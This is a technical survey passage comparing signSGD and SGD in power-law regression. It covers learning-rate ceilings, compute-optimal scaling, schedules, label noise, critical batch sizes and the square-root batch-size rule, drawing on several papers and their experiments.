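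For small learning rates the sum is about η/2 times the sum of the input variances, so the ceiling is about 2 divided by the sum of the variances, in line with the older bound for SGD on linear regression. If α is above 1/2, the variances have a finite sum (1.64 at α = 1), and the ceiling does not depend on model size. With a batch of one example, stability also requires η to be below 1. If α is below 1/2, the sum grows as v^(1−2α) and the ceiling falls as M^(−(1−2α)). At α = 0.25, the variances of 10,000 inputs add up to about 199, so the ceiling is about 0.01. With 160,000 inputs, the sum is about 799 and the ceiling is about 0.0025.

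SignSGD has no such feedback, because its noise does not depend on the loss. The previous section showed that it cannot diverge, so its ceiling needs another definition. Kim and colleagues count signSGD as stable if its noise floor stays bounded as the model grows. This requires η²M^(2−min(1, 2α)) to be at most about 1, so the ceiling is

η = M^(−1 + min(α, 1/2))

This falls with model size for every α, as M^(−1/2) if α is above 1/2 and as M^(−(1−α)) if α is below 1/2.

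Suppose a developer makes the model sixteen times larger. The table shows how much each ceiling falls.

| Feature decay α | signSGD's ceiling | SGD's ceiling | Fall for signSGD at 16 × M | Fall for SGD at 16 × M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | M^(−0.75) | M^(−0.5) | 8 times | 4 times |
| 0.4 | M^(−0.6) | M^(−0.2) | 5.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 | M^(−0.5) | constant | 4 times | none |

As α approaches zero, the variances become equal and both exponents approach 1, as in the previous section. Faster feature decay makes the problem easier for both optimizers, but it helps SGD more. SGD's learning-rate limit depends on the sum of the features' variances, while signSGD's depends on the sum of their standard deviations. The sum of the standard deviations can grow with M even when the sum of the variances does not. For example, if M features each have a variance of 1/M, the variances add up to 1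 and the standard deviations add up to √M.

The ceilings always differ by a factor of M^min(α, 1/2), the same factor that division by σᵢ adds to signSGD's effective learning rate. While the loss is still of order 1, signSGD and SGD therefore move at about the same speed when each is at its ceiling. In this sense, much of the difference between the ceilings is a matter of units. A signSGD learning rate is a distance per step, while an SGD learning rate multiplies a gradient that already shrinks as the features get smaller. Once the loss falls, the two optimizers behave differently because SGD's noise falls with the loss and signSGD's does not.

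signSGD trains poorly at its learning-rate ceiling. With α = β = 1 and M = 1,000, the ceiling is about 0.03, and the noise floor at that rate is about 1. A model that always predicts zero has a loss of 1.08 on this problem, so training would barely reduce the loss. SGD avoids this problem at its ceiling if α is above 1/2, because its noise keeps falling as training continues.

When α is below 1/2 and the number of steps is fixed, signSGD's aligned drift at the ceiling gets worse as the model grows, because M^α Tη equals M^(−(1−2α)) T there. Kim and colleagues do not count this as instability, since longer training makes up for it. SGD slows down in the same way at its ceiling.

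### Assumptions and numerical checks

Both formulas assume Gaussian inputs, a fresh example at every step and a constant learning rate, and the signSGD derivation also assumes a batch of one. Neither includes label noise, which matters because SGD's noise can keep falling only if the loss can approach zero. Wang and colleagues study signSGD with gradient noise that does not vanish, which belongs with the cases of noisy labels and larger batches.

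Neither derivation is a complete proof. Both replace the random sketch with a formula for its typical behaviour, a standard technique from random matrix theory. Elliot Paquette and his co-authors report good numerical evidence for this replacement but leave a proof to others, and Kim and colleagues also rely on simulations. The SGD derivation requires α above 1/4, although its authors expect the formula to hold more widely.

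For signSGD, the theorem of Xiao and colleagues does not cover power-law inputs, so Kim and colleagues derived the same equation another way. They also replaced the arcsine with a linear function, and they show that restoring the arcsine changes the speed of the drift by a factor of at most π/2 and does not change any of the exponents.

The simulations support the formulas at the sizes tested. For SGD, the feedback equation reproduces the measured loss curves of models with 200 to 12,800 weights. At α = 0.7 and β = 1.2, the ratio between the equation's exact solution and the sum of the four terms stays within constant bounds throughout training. The exponents are less certain at small sizes, because the measured values are still changing at the sizes one A100 GPU can simulate in a day. Near the boundaries between regimes, they can take extremely long to settle. A straight line can fit such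 data well and still give the wrong exponent.

Kim and colleagues ran signSGD with 200 weights, 800 inputs and η = 0.003. At α = 1 and β = 0, the measured loss curve matched the sum of the approximation error, the drift and the noise. At that setting and three others, including one in which the distorted drift matters, their simplified expression stayed within a constant factor of the measured loss, except in the first few iterations. They also measured the exponent of the aligned drift directly, early in training, where it dominates. The measured slopes agreed with the predicted exponents of 0.4 for α = 0.75 and β = 0, and 1.08 for α = 1 and β = 0.2.

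Kim and colleagues also looked for both effects in a small eight-layer transformer. They trained it on web text with SGD and with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. With one passage per step, noise dominates late in training. Doubling the learning rate from 0.00133 to 0.00266 raised the level at which AdamW's loss flattened out, but not SGD's. With 512 passages per step, which suppresses the noise, AdamW's loss fell along a steeper slope than SGD's. Both results agree with the theory, but they come from a single model size. Kim and colleagues also capped the length of every gradient at 1, so SGD did not follow the rule in the theory when gradients were large.

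## Power-law regression: the best learning rate for a compute budget

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose the model size M, the number of steps T and the learning rate η together. The budget is C = M × T. The compute-optimal loss is the lowest loss any combination can reach for a given C. In power-law regression, it falls as a power of C, and the size of that power is called the loss exponent. If the exponent is 1/3, a thousand times more compute cuts the loss by a factor of 10.

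For SGD with α above 1/2, the best learning rate is the ceiling. For signSGD, noise at the ceiling keeps the loss of order 1 however the developer splits the budget, so the loss exponent is 0 and the learning rate has to fall faster with model size than the ceiling does. Kim and colleagues therefore set η = M^(−e) and look for the e and the model size that give the largest loss exponent.

### One case by hand

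Take α above 1/2 and β below 1/2, where the distorted drift never matters. The signSGD loss then has three terms:

L ≈ M^(−(2α+2β−1)) + (M^(1/2) Tη)^(−2(2α+2β−1)/(2α−2β+1)) + η²M

They are the approximation error, the aligned drift and the update noise. Lowering η reduces the noise, but this stops helping once the noise is below the approximation error, and it slows the drift. The best η therefore makes the two equal:

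η²M = M^(−(2α+2β−1)), which gives η = M^(−(α+β))

More steps reduce the drift, which also stops helping once the drift is below the approximation error. Setting those two equal gives M^(1/2) Tη = M^(α−β+1/2). Substituting η leaves

T = M^(2α)

The budget is then C = M^(2α+1). Turned around, the best model size is M = C^(1/(2α+1)), and the loss is C^(−(2α+2β−1)/(2α+1)).

With α = 1 and β = 0, the best learning rate is 1/M, the best number of steps is M² and the loss is 1/M. A model ten times larger needs 100 times as many steps and 1,000 times as much compute. Its best learning rate and its loss are both one tenth as large.

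### How much of the fall comes from longer training

The rule η = M^(−(α+β)) combines an effect of size with an effect of training time, because the larger model also trains for longer. To separate them, suppose the developer trains every model for the same number of steps. Once the models are large enough for the approximation error to be negligible, the best learning rate balances drift against noise:

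η = M^(−1/2) T^(−(2α+2β−1)/(4α))

At a fixed T, the best learning rate falls only as M^(−1/2), the same rate as the ceiling. The rest of the decrease comes from T. A longer run reduces the drift further, so the learning rate must also be lower to reduce the noise.

With α = 1 and β = 0, the formula is η = M^(−1/2) T^(−1/4). Quadrupling the model at the same T halves the best rate. Along the compute-optimal path, quadrupling the model also means taking 16 times as many steps, which halves the rate again. A sweep over model sizes would therefore find an exponent of 1/2 if every run had the same number of steps, and 1 if the number of steps grew in the compute-optimal way.

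### The six regions

The same balancing works for other values of α and β, although different terms matter. In the table, s stands for 2α + 2β − 1.

| Input and target decay | Best learning rate | Best number of steps | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| α > 1/2, β < 1/2 | M^(−(α+β)) | M^(2α) | C^(−s/(2α+1)) |
| α < 1/2, β < 1/2 | M^(−(β+1/2)) | M | C^(−s/2) |
| α < 1/2, β between 1/2 and α + 1/2 | M^(−1) | M^(1 − 2α(2β−1)/s) | C^(−αs/(s − α(2β−1))) |
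| α < 1/2, β > α + 1/2 | M^(−1) | M^(1−α) | C^(−2α/(2−α)) |
| α > 1/2, β between 1/2 and α + 1/2 | M^(−1 − (2α−1)/(4β)) | M^(α/β) | C^(−s/(2α+2β)) |
| α > 1/2, β > α + 1/2 | M^(−1 − (2α−1)/(4α+2)) | M^(2α/(2α+1)) | C^(−4α/(4α+1)) |

In the first four rows, the best run ends when the model reaches the limit of what M weights can express. In the last two rows, the distorted drift slows the last part of training so much that stopping earlier and using the compute for a larger model gives a lower loss. When β is above α + 1/2, the best run ends at about the step where the aligned drift reaches zero.

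For α = 1 and β = 1.25, which fall in the fifth row, the best learning rate scales as M^(−1.2), the best number of steps as M^0.8 and the loss as C^(−7/9). If the model grows 16-fold, it should train for about 9 times as many steps. Total compute then rises by a factor of about 147, and the loss falls by a factor of about 48. The learning rate should fall by a factor of about 28, with a factor of 4 from the larger size at a fixed number of steps and a factor of 7 from the longer run.

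For SGD on the same problem, the learning rate stays constant, the best T is proportional to M, and the loss is proportional to C^(−3/4). The best signSGD run therefore uses a larger model and fewer steps than the best SGD run. With a budget of 10¹² and all constant factors set to 1, the best SGD run has a million weights and a million steps, while the best signSGD run has 4.6 million weights and 215,000 steps.

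### Where signSGD beats SGD

The next table compares the two optimizers at several settings.

| α | β | e for signSGD | e for SGD | Loss exponent, signSGD | Loss exponent, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.483 | 0.418 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.500 | 0.424 |
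| 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.09 | 0 | 0.722 | 0.643 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.778 | 0.750 |

SignSGD's best learning rate falls faster with size in every row, and Kim and colleagues find that this holds throughout the range they study. The optimizers have the same loss exponent when β is below 1/2, and also when α is above 1/2 and β lies between 1/2 and α. SignSGD has the better loss exponent when α is above 1/2 and β is above α, and in most of the region where α is between 1/4 and 1/2 and β is above 1/2.

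The ties follow from signSGD's effective learning rate, which is proportional to M^min(α, 1/2) η/√L. At the compute-optimal point the noise term equals the final loss, which fixes η at √L × M^(−1+min(α, 1/2)). The effective rate at the end of the run is then constant for α above 1/2 and M^(−(1−2α)) for α below 1/2, the same as SGD's ceilings. SignSGD's lower nominal rate is therefore no disadvantage by the end of the run, but signSGD also has no advantage over SGD as long as drift and approximation error determine SGD's loss.

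When β is above α, noise determines SGD's loss instead. At α = 1 and β = 1.25, SGD's aligned drift falls as T^(−1.75) and its noise as T^(−1.5). Lowering the learning rate always reduces signSGD's final noise, whereas it raises SGD's when α is above 1/2. It also makes signSGD's drift fall more slowly, but that drift falls steeply enough with T that the best compromise brings signSGD's loss below SGD's noise.

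The advantage of signSGD over SGD is modest for many values of α and β. At α = 1 and β = 1.25, a million times more compute reduces the loss by a factor only about 1.5 times larger for signSGD than for SGD. The gap is widest near α = 1/2 with β above 1, where the loss exponents approach 2/3 for signSGD and 1/2 for SGD. With those exponents, the factor would be 10 times larger for signSGD.

SGD does slightly better than signSGD in one region, where α is below 1/3 and β is large. At α = 0.3 and β = 2, the formulas give loss exponents of 0.360 for SGD and 0.353 for signSGD.

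Kim and colleagues also compare signSGD with DANA-decaying, a form of SGD whose momentum settings depend on model size. DANA-decaying has a larger loss exponent than plain SGD, which shrinks the region where signSGD does better but does not eliminate it.

### The cost of a wrong exponent

A developer won't know α and β exactly, so it matters how quickly the result gets worse away from the best e. For α above 1/2 and β below 1/2, Kim and colleagues derive the loss exponent for any e, with the model size chosen to suit that e:

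(2e−1)s / (2α(2e−1) + s) if e is between 1/2 and α + β

s / (α − β + e + 1) if e is above α + β

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the best e is 1, which gives a loss exponent of 0.455. The exponent drops to 0.408 at e = 1.25, to 0.313 at e = 0.75, and to zero at e = 0.5, the ceiling. A learning rate that falls too fast only slows training, which more steps can make up for, but one that falls too slowly leaves a noise floor that no amount of training removes. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a high e and lowering it in later attempts.

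### Why learning-rate schedules help signSGD

All these results assume a constant learning rate, but most language-model training lowers the rate towards the end. Kim and colleagues analyze a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises linearly, stays constant for most of the run and then falls as the number of decay steps to the power −c, with c between 0 and 1.

The schedule works because drift and noise depend on different parts of it. The drift depends on the sum of the learning rates over the whole run, which a short decay at the end hardly changes. The noise depends mostly on the last steps, because later drift removes most of the noise that earlier steps added. In the region where α is above 1/2 and β is below 1/2, the decay replaces the noise term η²M with at most about

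η²M T^(−2c) + η^(1/(2α)) M^(1/(4α)) T^(−(1−c)(1−1/(2α)))

The first part is the noise from the final steps, and it falls as c rises. The second part is old noise that the drift has not yet removed. It grows with c, because a lower learning rate at the end removes old noise more slowly. The best c balances the two parts.

At α = 1 and β = 0, the best c is 1/11, which gives a gentle decay. If it covers the last 100,000 steps of a million-step run, the final rate is still about 35% of the peak. With this decay, the best peak rate scales as M^(−0.83) instead of M^(−1), and the best number of steps scales as M^1.83 instead of M². For 10,000 weights, ignoring constant factors, that is about 4.6 times fewer steps for the same loss. The loss exponent rises from 0.333 to 0.353.

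Kim and colleagues prove a gain when α is above 1/2 and β is below (2α−1)/(2(4α−1)). The limit on β is 1/6 at α = 1 and approaches 1/4 as α grows, so the gain needs inputs that decay fast and targets that decay slowly. They start with a simpler stable-decay schedule and find that adding a warmup does not change the exponent. In the same region, linear decay gives the same bound for α below 1, and cosine decay does so for α below 1.5.

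With a constant learning rate, signSGD and SGD have the same loss exponent in this region. No bounded schedule raises SGD's exponent there, because noise does not limit SGD, so signSGD with a schedule does better. Whether schedules help signSGD in the other regions is still open, because the proof gives an upper bound on the noise but no matching lower bound.

### Experiments on the exponents

To measure the exponents, Kim and colleagues train models of many sizes with η proportional to M^(−e), taking e from the theory, and plot each model's loss against compute on logarithmic axes. The lower edge of all the curves together is the compute-optimal loss, and its slope is the loss exponent. The model whose curve touches the edge at a given budget has the best size for that budget.

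Most of the measured exponents for the loss and the model size are within 0.04 of the predictions, and all are within 0.06. That is good agreement for small simulations, but the differences between the optimizers are not much larger than these errors. At (α, β) = (0.4, 0.8), the predicted gap is 0.065 and the measured exponents are off by up to 0.04. SignSGD's curve is visibly steeper there, and at (0.4, 1) and (0.7, 1.1), where the predicted gaps are close to 0.08. An error of 0.04 would hide the gap of 0.028 at (1, 1.25). The schedule experiment at (1, 0) is more precise. Its errors are within 0.01, and the predicted gain is 0.02.

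The runs use the value of e from the theory, so they confirm the predicted loss at that learning rate. Without a sweep over learning rates, they don't show that this rate is the best one.

For SGD, *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* measures the best model size on the line β = α, where the noise begins to limit SGD. The theory gives a best model size that grows as C^(1/2). Two fitting methods borrowed from research on language models give exponents of 0.508 and 0.525.

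Kim and colleagues also test two models outside the theory. In one, the mixing matrix that turns inputs into features is trainable instead of fixed. They conjecture that Adam follows the same law as signSGD, and at α = 1 and β = 1.25, Adam and sign descent have similar loss exponents, both steeper than gradient descent's. Training with small batches was unstable, so these runs use exact gradients and have no batch noise. In the theory, batch noise is the source of signSGD's advantage, so the agreement must have some other cause.

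The other test trains five small transformers of different sizes on web text for 100,000 steps each, with one passage of 1,024 tokens per step. The loss scales as compute to the power −0.021 with AdamW and −0.005 with SGD, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 5% with AdamW and 1% with SGD. AdamW does better, as the theory would suggest, but the size of the gap is hard to compare with the regression because a language model's loss cannot approach zero.

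### A conjecture about where signSGD gains

SignSGD does better than SGD at large β, and also at small β when the learning rate decays. Kim and colleagues offer a hypothesis that would explain both. SGD takes small steps in directions where gradients are small, so it needs many steps to reach the target weights in those directions unless they are small too. SignSGD evens out the step sizes, so it should do better wherever the target decays more slowly than the gradient.

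The average gradient decays roughly as i^(−2α) along the i-th direction, and simulations match this within 0.13. The target hardly decays when β is small. When β is large, it drops quickly and then levels off, because the random mixing of the inputs leaves an error that does not shrink. At α = 0.7, a plot shows little decay for β = 0.1 and an early plateau for β = 1.1. The decay lasts longer for β = 0.6, where signSGD has no proven advantage.

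This remains a conjecture, and it has weaknesses. At α = 0.7 and β = 0.6, the true weights decay as i^(−0.6) and the gradient as i^(−1.4), so the criterion, taken literally, would predict a gain in this middle region too. The sign operation also acts on individual weights, not on the directions in which the gradient decays, so it does little to even out the step sizes across those directions. The noise argument explains the gains at large β without this hypothesis.

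## Noisy labels and larger batches

The formulas in the last two sections assume that the right weights would predict every target exactly and that each step uses one example. Neither assumption holds in language-model training, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, so the loss levels off well above zero, and because each step averages the gradient over many passages. In a paper accepted at NeurIPS 2026, Wang and colleagues work out the best learning rates for SGD and signSGD on a power-law regression with label noise and batches of any size. They extend a result for SGD from *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025). A functional scaling law is a formula for the loss at every step of a run under any learning-rate schedule.

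### The regression problem

Input j is Gaussian with variance λⱼ = j^(−q) and contributes j^(−1−sq) to the average squared target. These are the same power laws as in the previous sections, with q = 2α and s now denoting (2α + 2β − 1)/(2α). When s is small, much of the target depends on low-variance inputs, which take a long time to learn. The label noise has variance 1.

Each weight multiplies one input, without the random mixing in the problem that Kim and colleagues study. The model has infinitely many weights, so there is no approximation error and the formulas don't include the model size M. They depend instead on the data budget D = B × T, the total number of examples. Label noise adds a constant to the loss that training cannot remove, so all the results below are for the excess loss, which is the loss minus that constant.

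### How noise smooths the sign

Once the model is reasonably accurate, the prediction error is mostly label noise, with a typical size of 1. One example's gradient for weight j is this error times input j, so its noise has a standard deviation of about √λⱼ. Averaging over a batch of B examples reduces that to √(λⱼ/B). The true gradient is λⱼδⱼ, where δⱼ is the error in weight j.

The sign of a single number jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, but the average sign of a noisy number changes gradually. When Gaussian noise is much larger than the true gradient, the average sign is about 0.80 times the ratio of gradient to noise, as Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues found. Here that ratio is √(Bλⱼ) δⱼ, so the average movement of weight j per step is

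signSGD: −0.80 η √B √λⱼ δⱼ

SGD: −η λⱼ δⱼ

On average, signSGD behaves like SGD with a separate learning rate for each weight, 0.80η√(B/λⱼ). If q = 4, the tenth input has a variance of 1/10,000, and its weight has 100 times the learning rate of the first. This is the diagonal preconditioning that Xiao and colleagues described, and it evens out the learning speeds because the noise is large where the curvature λⱼ is large.

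Label noise also stops signSGD's effective learning rate from rising as the loss falls, because the gradient noise no longer shrinks as the model improves.

The linear formula holds only for weights within about 1/√(Bλⱼ) of their targets. A weight farther away has a gradient with the same sign at nearly every step, so it moves by about η per step. Wang and colleagues call this phase burn-in, and their law applies once it is over. For s = 1 and q = 4, burn-in ends when the learning rates used so far add up to about 1.

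### Faster learning, slower forgetting

Both laws use a training time t in place of the number of steps. For SGD, t is the sum of the learning rates so far, and for signSGD it is √B times that sum. The excess loss is the part of the target not yet learned plus the noise left over from every earlier step.

| | SGD | signSGD |
|---|---|---|
| Target not yet learned at time t | t^(−s) | t^(−2s) |
| Noise added by one step | η²/B | η² |
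| Fraction of that noise left after a further time t | t^(−(2−1/q)) | t^(−(2−2/q)) |

The exponents come from counting how many inputs each optimizer has learned. By time t, SGD has learned the first t^(1/q) inputs, as in the noise-free problem. SignSGD replaces the curvature λⱼ with √λⱼ, so it has learned the first t^(2/q). The inputs beyond the J-th contribute J^(−sq) in total, which gives t^(−s) for SGD and t^(−2s) for signSGD. With q = 4 and t = 10,000, SGD has learned about 10 inputs and signSGD about 100.

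A similar sum gives the noise. A signSGD step moves every weight by η in a nearly random direction, which adds about η²λⱼ to the loss through weight j. After a further time t, noise is left only in the slow weights, those with j above t^(2/q), and summing j^(−q) over them gives about t^(−(2−2/q)). SGD's random movement is smaller on inputs with little variance, so it adds η²λⱼ²/B through weight j, and summing j^(−2q) over j above t^(1/q) gives about t^(−(2−1/q)). The noise decays more slowly under signSGD because more of it is in the slow weights.

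Wang and colleagues prove the signSGD law for a continuous-time model whose gradient noise is Gaussian and does not change during training. They then simulate the step-by-step algorithm with 512 weights, s = 0.3 and q = 4. They fit the law's constants to the loss curves of two learning-rate schedules and closely predict the curve for a third.

### The peak learning rate

With a constant learning rate, noise from the last few steps has no time to fade. Wang and colleagues therefore use schedules that start at a peak rate η and fall to zero as (1 − k/T)^p, where k is the current step. If p is large enough, the last steps add almost no noise. The noise that matters then comes from the bulk of the run and has had a time of about t to fade.

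Ignoring constants, the total noise added over the run is Tη²/B for SGD and Tη² for signSGD. Since T = D/B, and t is Tη for SGD and √B Tη for signSGD, both totals equal t²/D. Multiplying by the fraction left gives

SGD loss: t^(−s) + t^(1/q)/D

signSGD loss: t^(−2s) + t^(2/q)/D

The batch size has cancelled out. The best t makes the two terms equal, and solving for the learning rate gives

SGD: η = B × D^(−1 + 1/(s+1/q))

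signSGD: η = √B × D^(−1 + 1/(2s+2/q))

For s = 1 and q = 4, the peak learning rate is B × D^(−0.2) for SGD and √B × D^(−0.6) for signSGD, and both optimizers reach a loss of D^(−0.8). When the batch size quadruples, SGD's peak rate should rise by a factor of 4 and signSGD's by a factor of 2. When the data budget grows tenfold at a fixed batch size, SGD's peak rate should fall by a factor of 1.6 and signSGD's by a factor of 4. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so a sweep over model sizes would show this decrease even though the formulas don't include M.

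*Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) derives the same dependence on batch size from general convergence bounds. It gives a best learning rate of √B × D^(−1/2) for adaptive methods such as Adam and B × D^(−1/2) for SGD. The exponent of D is fixed in these results, but in the regression it depends on the problem.

SGD's learning-rate ceiling is a constant here, while under the signSGD law √B η must stay below about 1. When s + 1/q is below 1, SGD would need a rate above its ceiling to learn the target in time, so it has to stay at the ceiling and its loss falls only as D^(−s). SignSGD reaches its limit only when s + 1/q is below 1/2. The table shows the results for q = 4.

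| s | Loss exponent in D, SGD | Loss exponent in D, signSGD | Fall of the peak rate with D, SGD | Fall of the peak rate with D, signSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | D^(−0.2) | D^(−0.6) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | none | D^(−0.33) |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 | none | D^(−0.09) |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | none | none |

Within the continuous-time model, no schedule that respects the limits achieves a better exponent. SignSGD's gains at small s are much larger than in the noise-free regression and have a different cause. Here signSGD does better where SGD runs out of time, whereas in the noise-free problem it did better where noise limited SGD. Wang and colleagues checked the case s = 0.3 with budgets from 1,000 to 32,000 examples, tuning each optimizer's peak rate at every budget. SignSGD's loss fell more steeply than SGD's, as predicted by the theory, which implies a 6.6-fold reduction over that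 range for signSGD and a 2.8-fold reduction for SGD.

### Critical batch sizes

A large batch lets many machines work in parallel, so a run takes fewer steps and less time. Beyond some size, though, the final loss gets worse even with a retuned learning rate. The critical batch size is the largest batch size that still gives about the same loss as a batch size of one on the same data.

The limits on the learning rate determine the critical batch size. η is at most about 1 for SGD and √B η is at most about 1 for signSGD, so each step of either optimizer adds at most about 1 to the training time t. For s = 1 and q = 4, SGD needs t = D^0.8 and signSGD needs t = D^0.4, so each needs at least about that many steps. Dividing D by these step counts gives critical batch sizes of D^0.2 for SGD and D^0.6 for signSGD.

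With a million examples and all constants set to 1, SGD can use a batch of about 16 and needs 63,000 steps, while signSGD can use a batch of about 4,000 and needs 250. At other values of s, if the peak rate in the table above falls as D^−a, the critical batch size grows as D^a. SGD therefore gains nothing from larger batches when s is 0.5 or less. The theorem covers s below 3/2 − 1/q, which is 1.25 here.

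Wang and colleagues also measured critical batch sizes directly, retuning the peak rate at every batch size and allowing the loss to rise by 20%. With 32,000 examples, the critical batch was 2,000 for signSGD and 16 for SGD. That simulation let signSGD use any rate up to 1, and when they held the rate to the theory's limit of 1/√B, the critical batch fell to 256. The fairer comparison with the formula, which gives about 500 with its constant set to 1, is therefore 256. The result of 2,000 shows that signSGD can use rates for which the theory offers no guarantee. As the budget rose from 2,000 to 128,000 examples, the critical batch grew faster for signSGD and Adam than for SGD. Wang and colleagues note that the experiment with a common limit of 1 does not directly test the exponent 0.6.

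Some evidence from language models also supports this. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 30 million weights at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096, tuning four optimizers separately at each size. SGD, Adam and the other two reached similar losses with the smallest batches, and the gap between them widened as the batch grew.

### When sign updates correct for curvature

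SignSGD has an advantage in the regression only if the gradient noise is larger for weights with higher curvature and each weight corresponds to a single direction of the data.

If the noise is the same size for every weight, dividing by it rescales all the learning rates equally, so signSGD learns the slow directions no sooner than SGD. Rotating the inputs, or mixing them at random as Kim and colleagues do, has the same effect because it gives all the weights similar noise.

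Wang and colleagues tested both conditions with 512 weights, s = 0.3, a budget of 32,000 examples and the same total noise in every run. In one experiment, they made the noise variance of each weight proportional to λⱼ^γ and varied γ from 0 (equal noise) to 1 (noise matched to curvature). SignSGD beat SGD only when γ was close to 1. In the other, they kept the noise matched to the curvature and rotated the problem by increasing amounts, so that the directions of high curvature no longer lined up with single weights. SignSGD's advantage weakened as the rotation increased.

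The rotation method comes from Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*. They found that Adam performs much worse when a rotation removes the favourable alignment with individual weights, while SGD is provably unaffected.

Wang and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental evidence that gradient noise in deep networks aligns with curvature. The condition on individual weights is harder to justify, because there is no obvious reason for each weight to correspond to a single direction of curvature.

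### A test on a language model

Wang and colleagues trained a transformer with about 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens (pieces of words), using signSGD and Adam. They wanted to see whether the law's form, with √B inside the training time, also describes real loss curves.

They fitted the law's seven constants to the loss curves for batches of 64 and 128 passages at a constant learning rate of 0.0005. The fitted law then predicted the curve for a batch of 256 well for both optimizers. In a harder test for Adam, they fitted only the first half of the two smaller-batch curves, and the law predicted the second halves and the whole curve for a batch of 256 with small errors. At twice the learning rate, the long-range predictions were somewhat worse. They conclude that the signSGD law captures the effect of batch size better than the SGD law, in which training time does not depend on √B.

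The experiments cover only a fourfold range of batch sizes, over which √B doubles. They examine the shape of the loss curves at a given learning rate. They do not search for the best rate at each batch size, so they do not test the formulas for the peak rate on language models.

### Where the square-root rule came from

Experiments published in 2014 and 2017 showed that the learning rate for SGD should rise in proportion to the batch size. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues derived a different rule for RMSprop and Adam in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022), in which the learning rate rises with the square root of the batch size. Others had found this rule by experiment or justified it only near convergence.

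Their simplest case has a constant gradient ḡ and much larger noise with standard deviation σ. RMSprop divides each gradient by roughly σ. After k steps, a weight has moved kηḡ/σ on average, with a random spread of variance kη². If the batch grows by a factor of κ, σ falls by a factor of √κ. A run with k/κ steps and a learning rate of √κ η then has the same average movement and spread. For SGD, which doesn't divide by σ, the same argument gives a learning rate of κη.

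The full rule for Adam also multiplies 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by κ and divides ε by √κ. For a batch four times as large, η doubles, β₁ goes from 0.9 to 0.6 and β₂ from 0.999 to 0.996. Malladi and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with batches from 256 to 8,192, and test accuracy varied by at most 3 percentage points. In larger vision tests, the gap between small and large batches was at most 1.5 points.

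Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues dispute the proof for RMSprop because changing the noise level also changes the starting value of one quantity in the equation, so the two runs do not follow the same path. In their view, the rule appears valid only close to convergence.

The rule is also meant to make a large-batch run imitate a small-batch one, which is a different goal from finding the lowest loss. The regression of Wang and colleagues arrives at the same √B by minimizing the final loss, but measurements on language models are less tidy:

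- *ScheduleFree+* (2026) confirmed that square-root scaling beats linear scaling in language-model pretraining. AdamW's loss nevertheless worsened sharply at about 4 million tokens per batch.
- *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) swept the learning rate at batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The best rate grew as B^0.558, and the lowest loss hardly changed.
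- Marek and colleagues found that Adam's best rate rose only about threefold between batches of 1 and 1,024 sequences, where the square-root rule would give a factor of 32.

A partial explanation is that the rule holds only while noise dominates the gradient. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that the best rate follows a curve that flattens at large batches, so the exponent falls gradually towards zero. It adds that when a developer raises the batch size partway through a run, Adam's average of squared gradients lags behind, which can push the exponent above 1/2. But the flattening would not explain Marek and colleagues' result, because their batch sizes start at a single sequence, where noise should be strongest.

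Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, trace part of the trouble to differences between directions in weight space. In a simple quadratic model, the best signSGD learning rate η grows roughly as √B in directions where noise is large compared with curvature, and closer to linearly in B where noise is small. The near-linear growth makes sense because a nearly noise-free sign moves a weight by η per step, so with a tenth as many steps the weight needs ten times the rate to cover the same distance.

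They then tested a language model trained with Muon. Partway through training, they raised the batch size 16-fold and the learning rate fourfold, the square root of the batch increase. This made the loss higher than in a run that kept the small batch. Keeping small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of roughly 85 million directions removed between 35% and 59.5% of the gap, while keeping them in 768 random directions removed at most 3%.

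### Can the best learning rate fall at large batches?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Surge Phenomenon in Optimal Learning Rate and Batch Size Scaling* that for sign-based optimizers, the best learning rate first rises and then falls as batch size increases. They call this the surge phenomenon.

苏 (2025), in the blog post *Rethinking Learning Rate and Batch Size (II)*, gives a short derivation. It looks for the learning rate that lowers the loss most in a single signSGD step. Let r measure how reliable the signs are:

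r = 1/√(1 + B₀/B)

where B₀ is the total variance of one example's gradient divided by the squared length of the true gradient. For tiny batches r is close to 0, and for huge ones it approaches 1. The best rate is then approximately

η = G / (A/r + C r)

G is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A is the sum of the curvatures along the individual weights. C is the sum of the interactions between weights, and it is positive when the loss's curvature from moving all the weights together along the signs of their gradients is greater than A.

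With small batches, A/r dominates and the best rate grows as √B. With large batches, the weights move together in a consistent direction, so the interactions matter more. If C is larger than A, the best rate peaks at r = √(A/C) and then declines to G/(A + C). For example, if C = 9A, the peak comes at a batch of B₀/8, and the best rate for very large batches is 40% below it. If C is zero or negative, the best rate only rises. Wang and colleagues' regression has independent inputs, so C is zero and the best rate cannot decline.

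Li and colleagues tested the prediction with Adam on two image classifiers and two language models. They trained each model to a chosen loss, then continued for 10 to 300 more steps at many learning rates and recorded which rate lowered the loss most. On the image tasks, the best rate rose to a peak and then fell as batch size grew, and the peak moved to larger batches as training went on. The evidence from the smaller language model was weaker, because a curve that only rises also fitted the results well.

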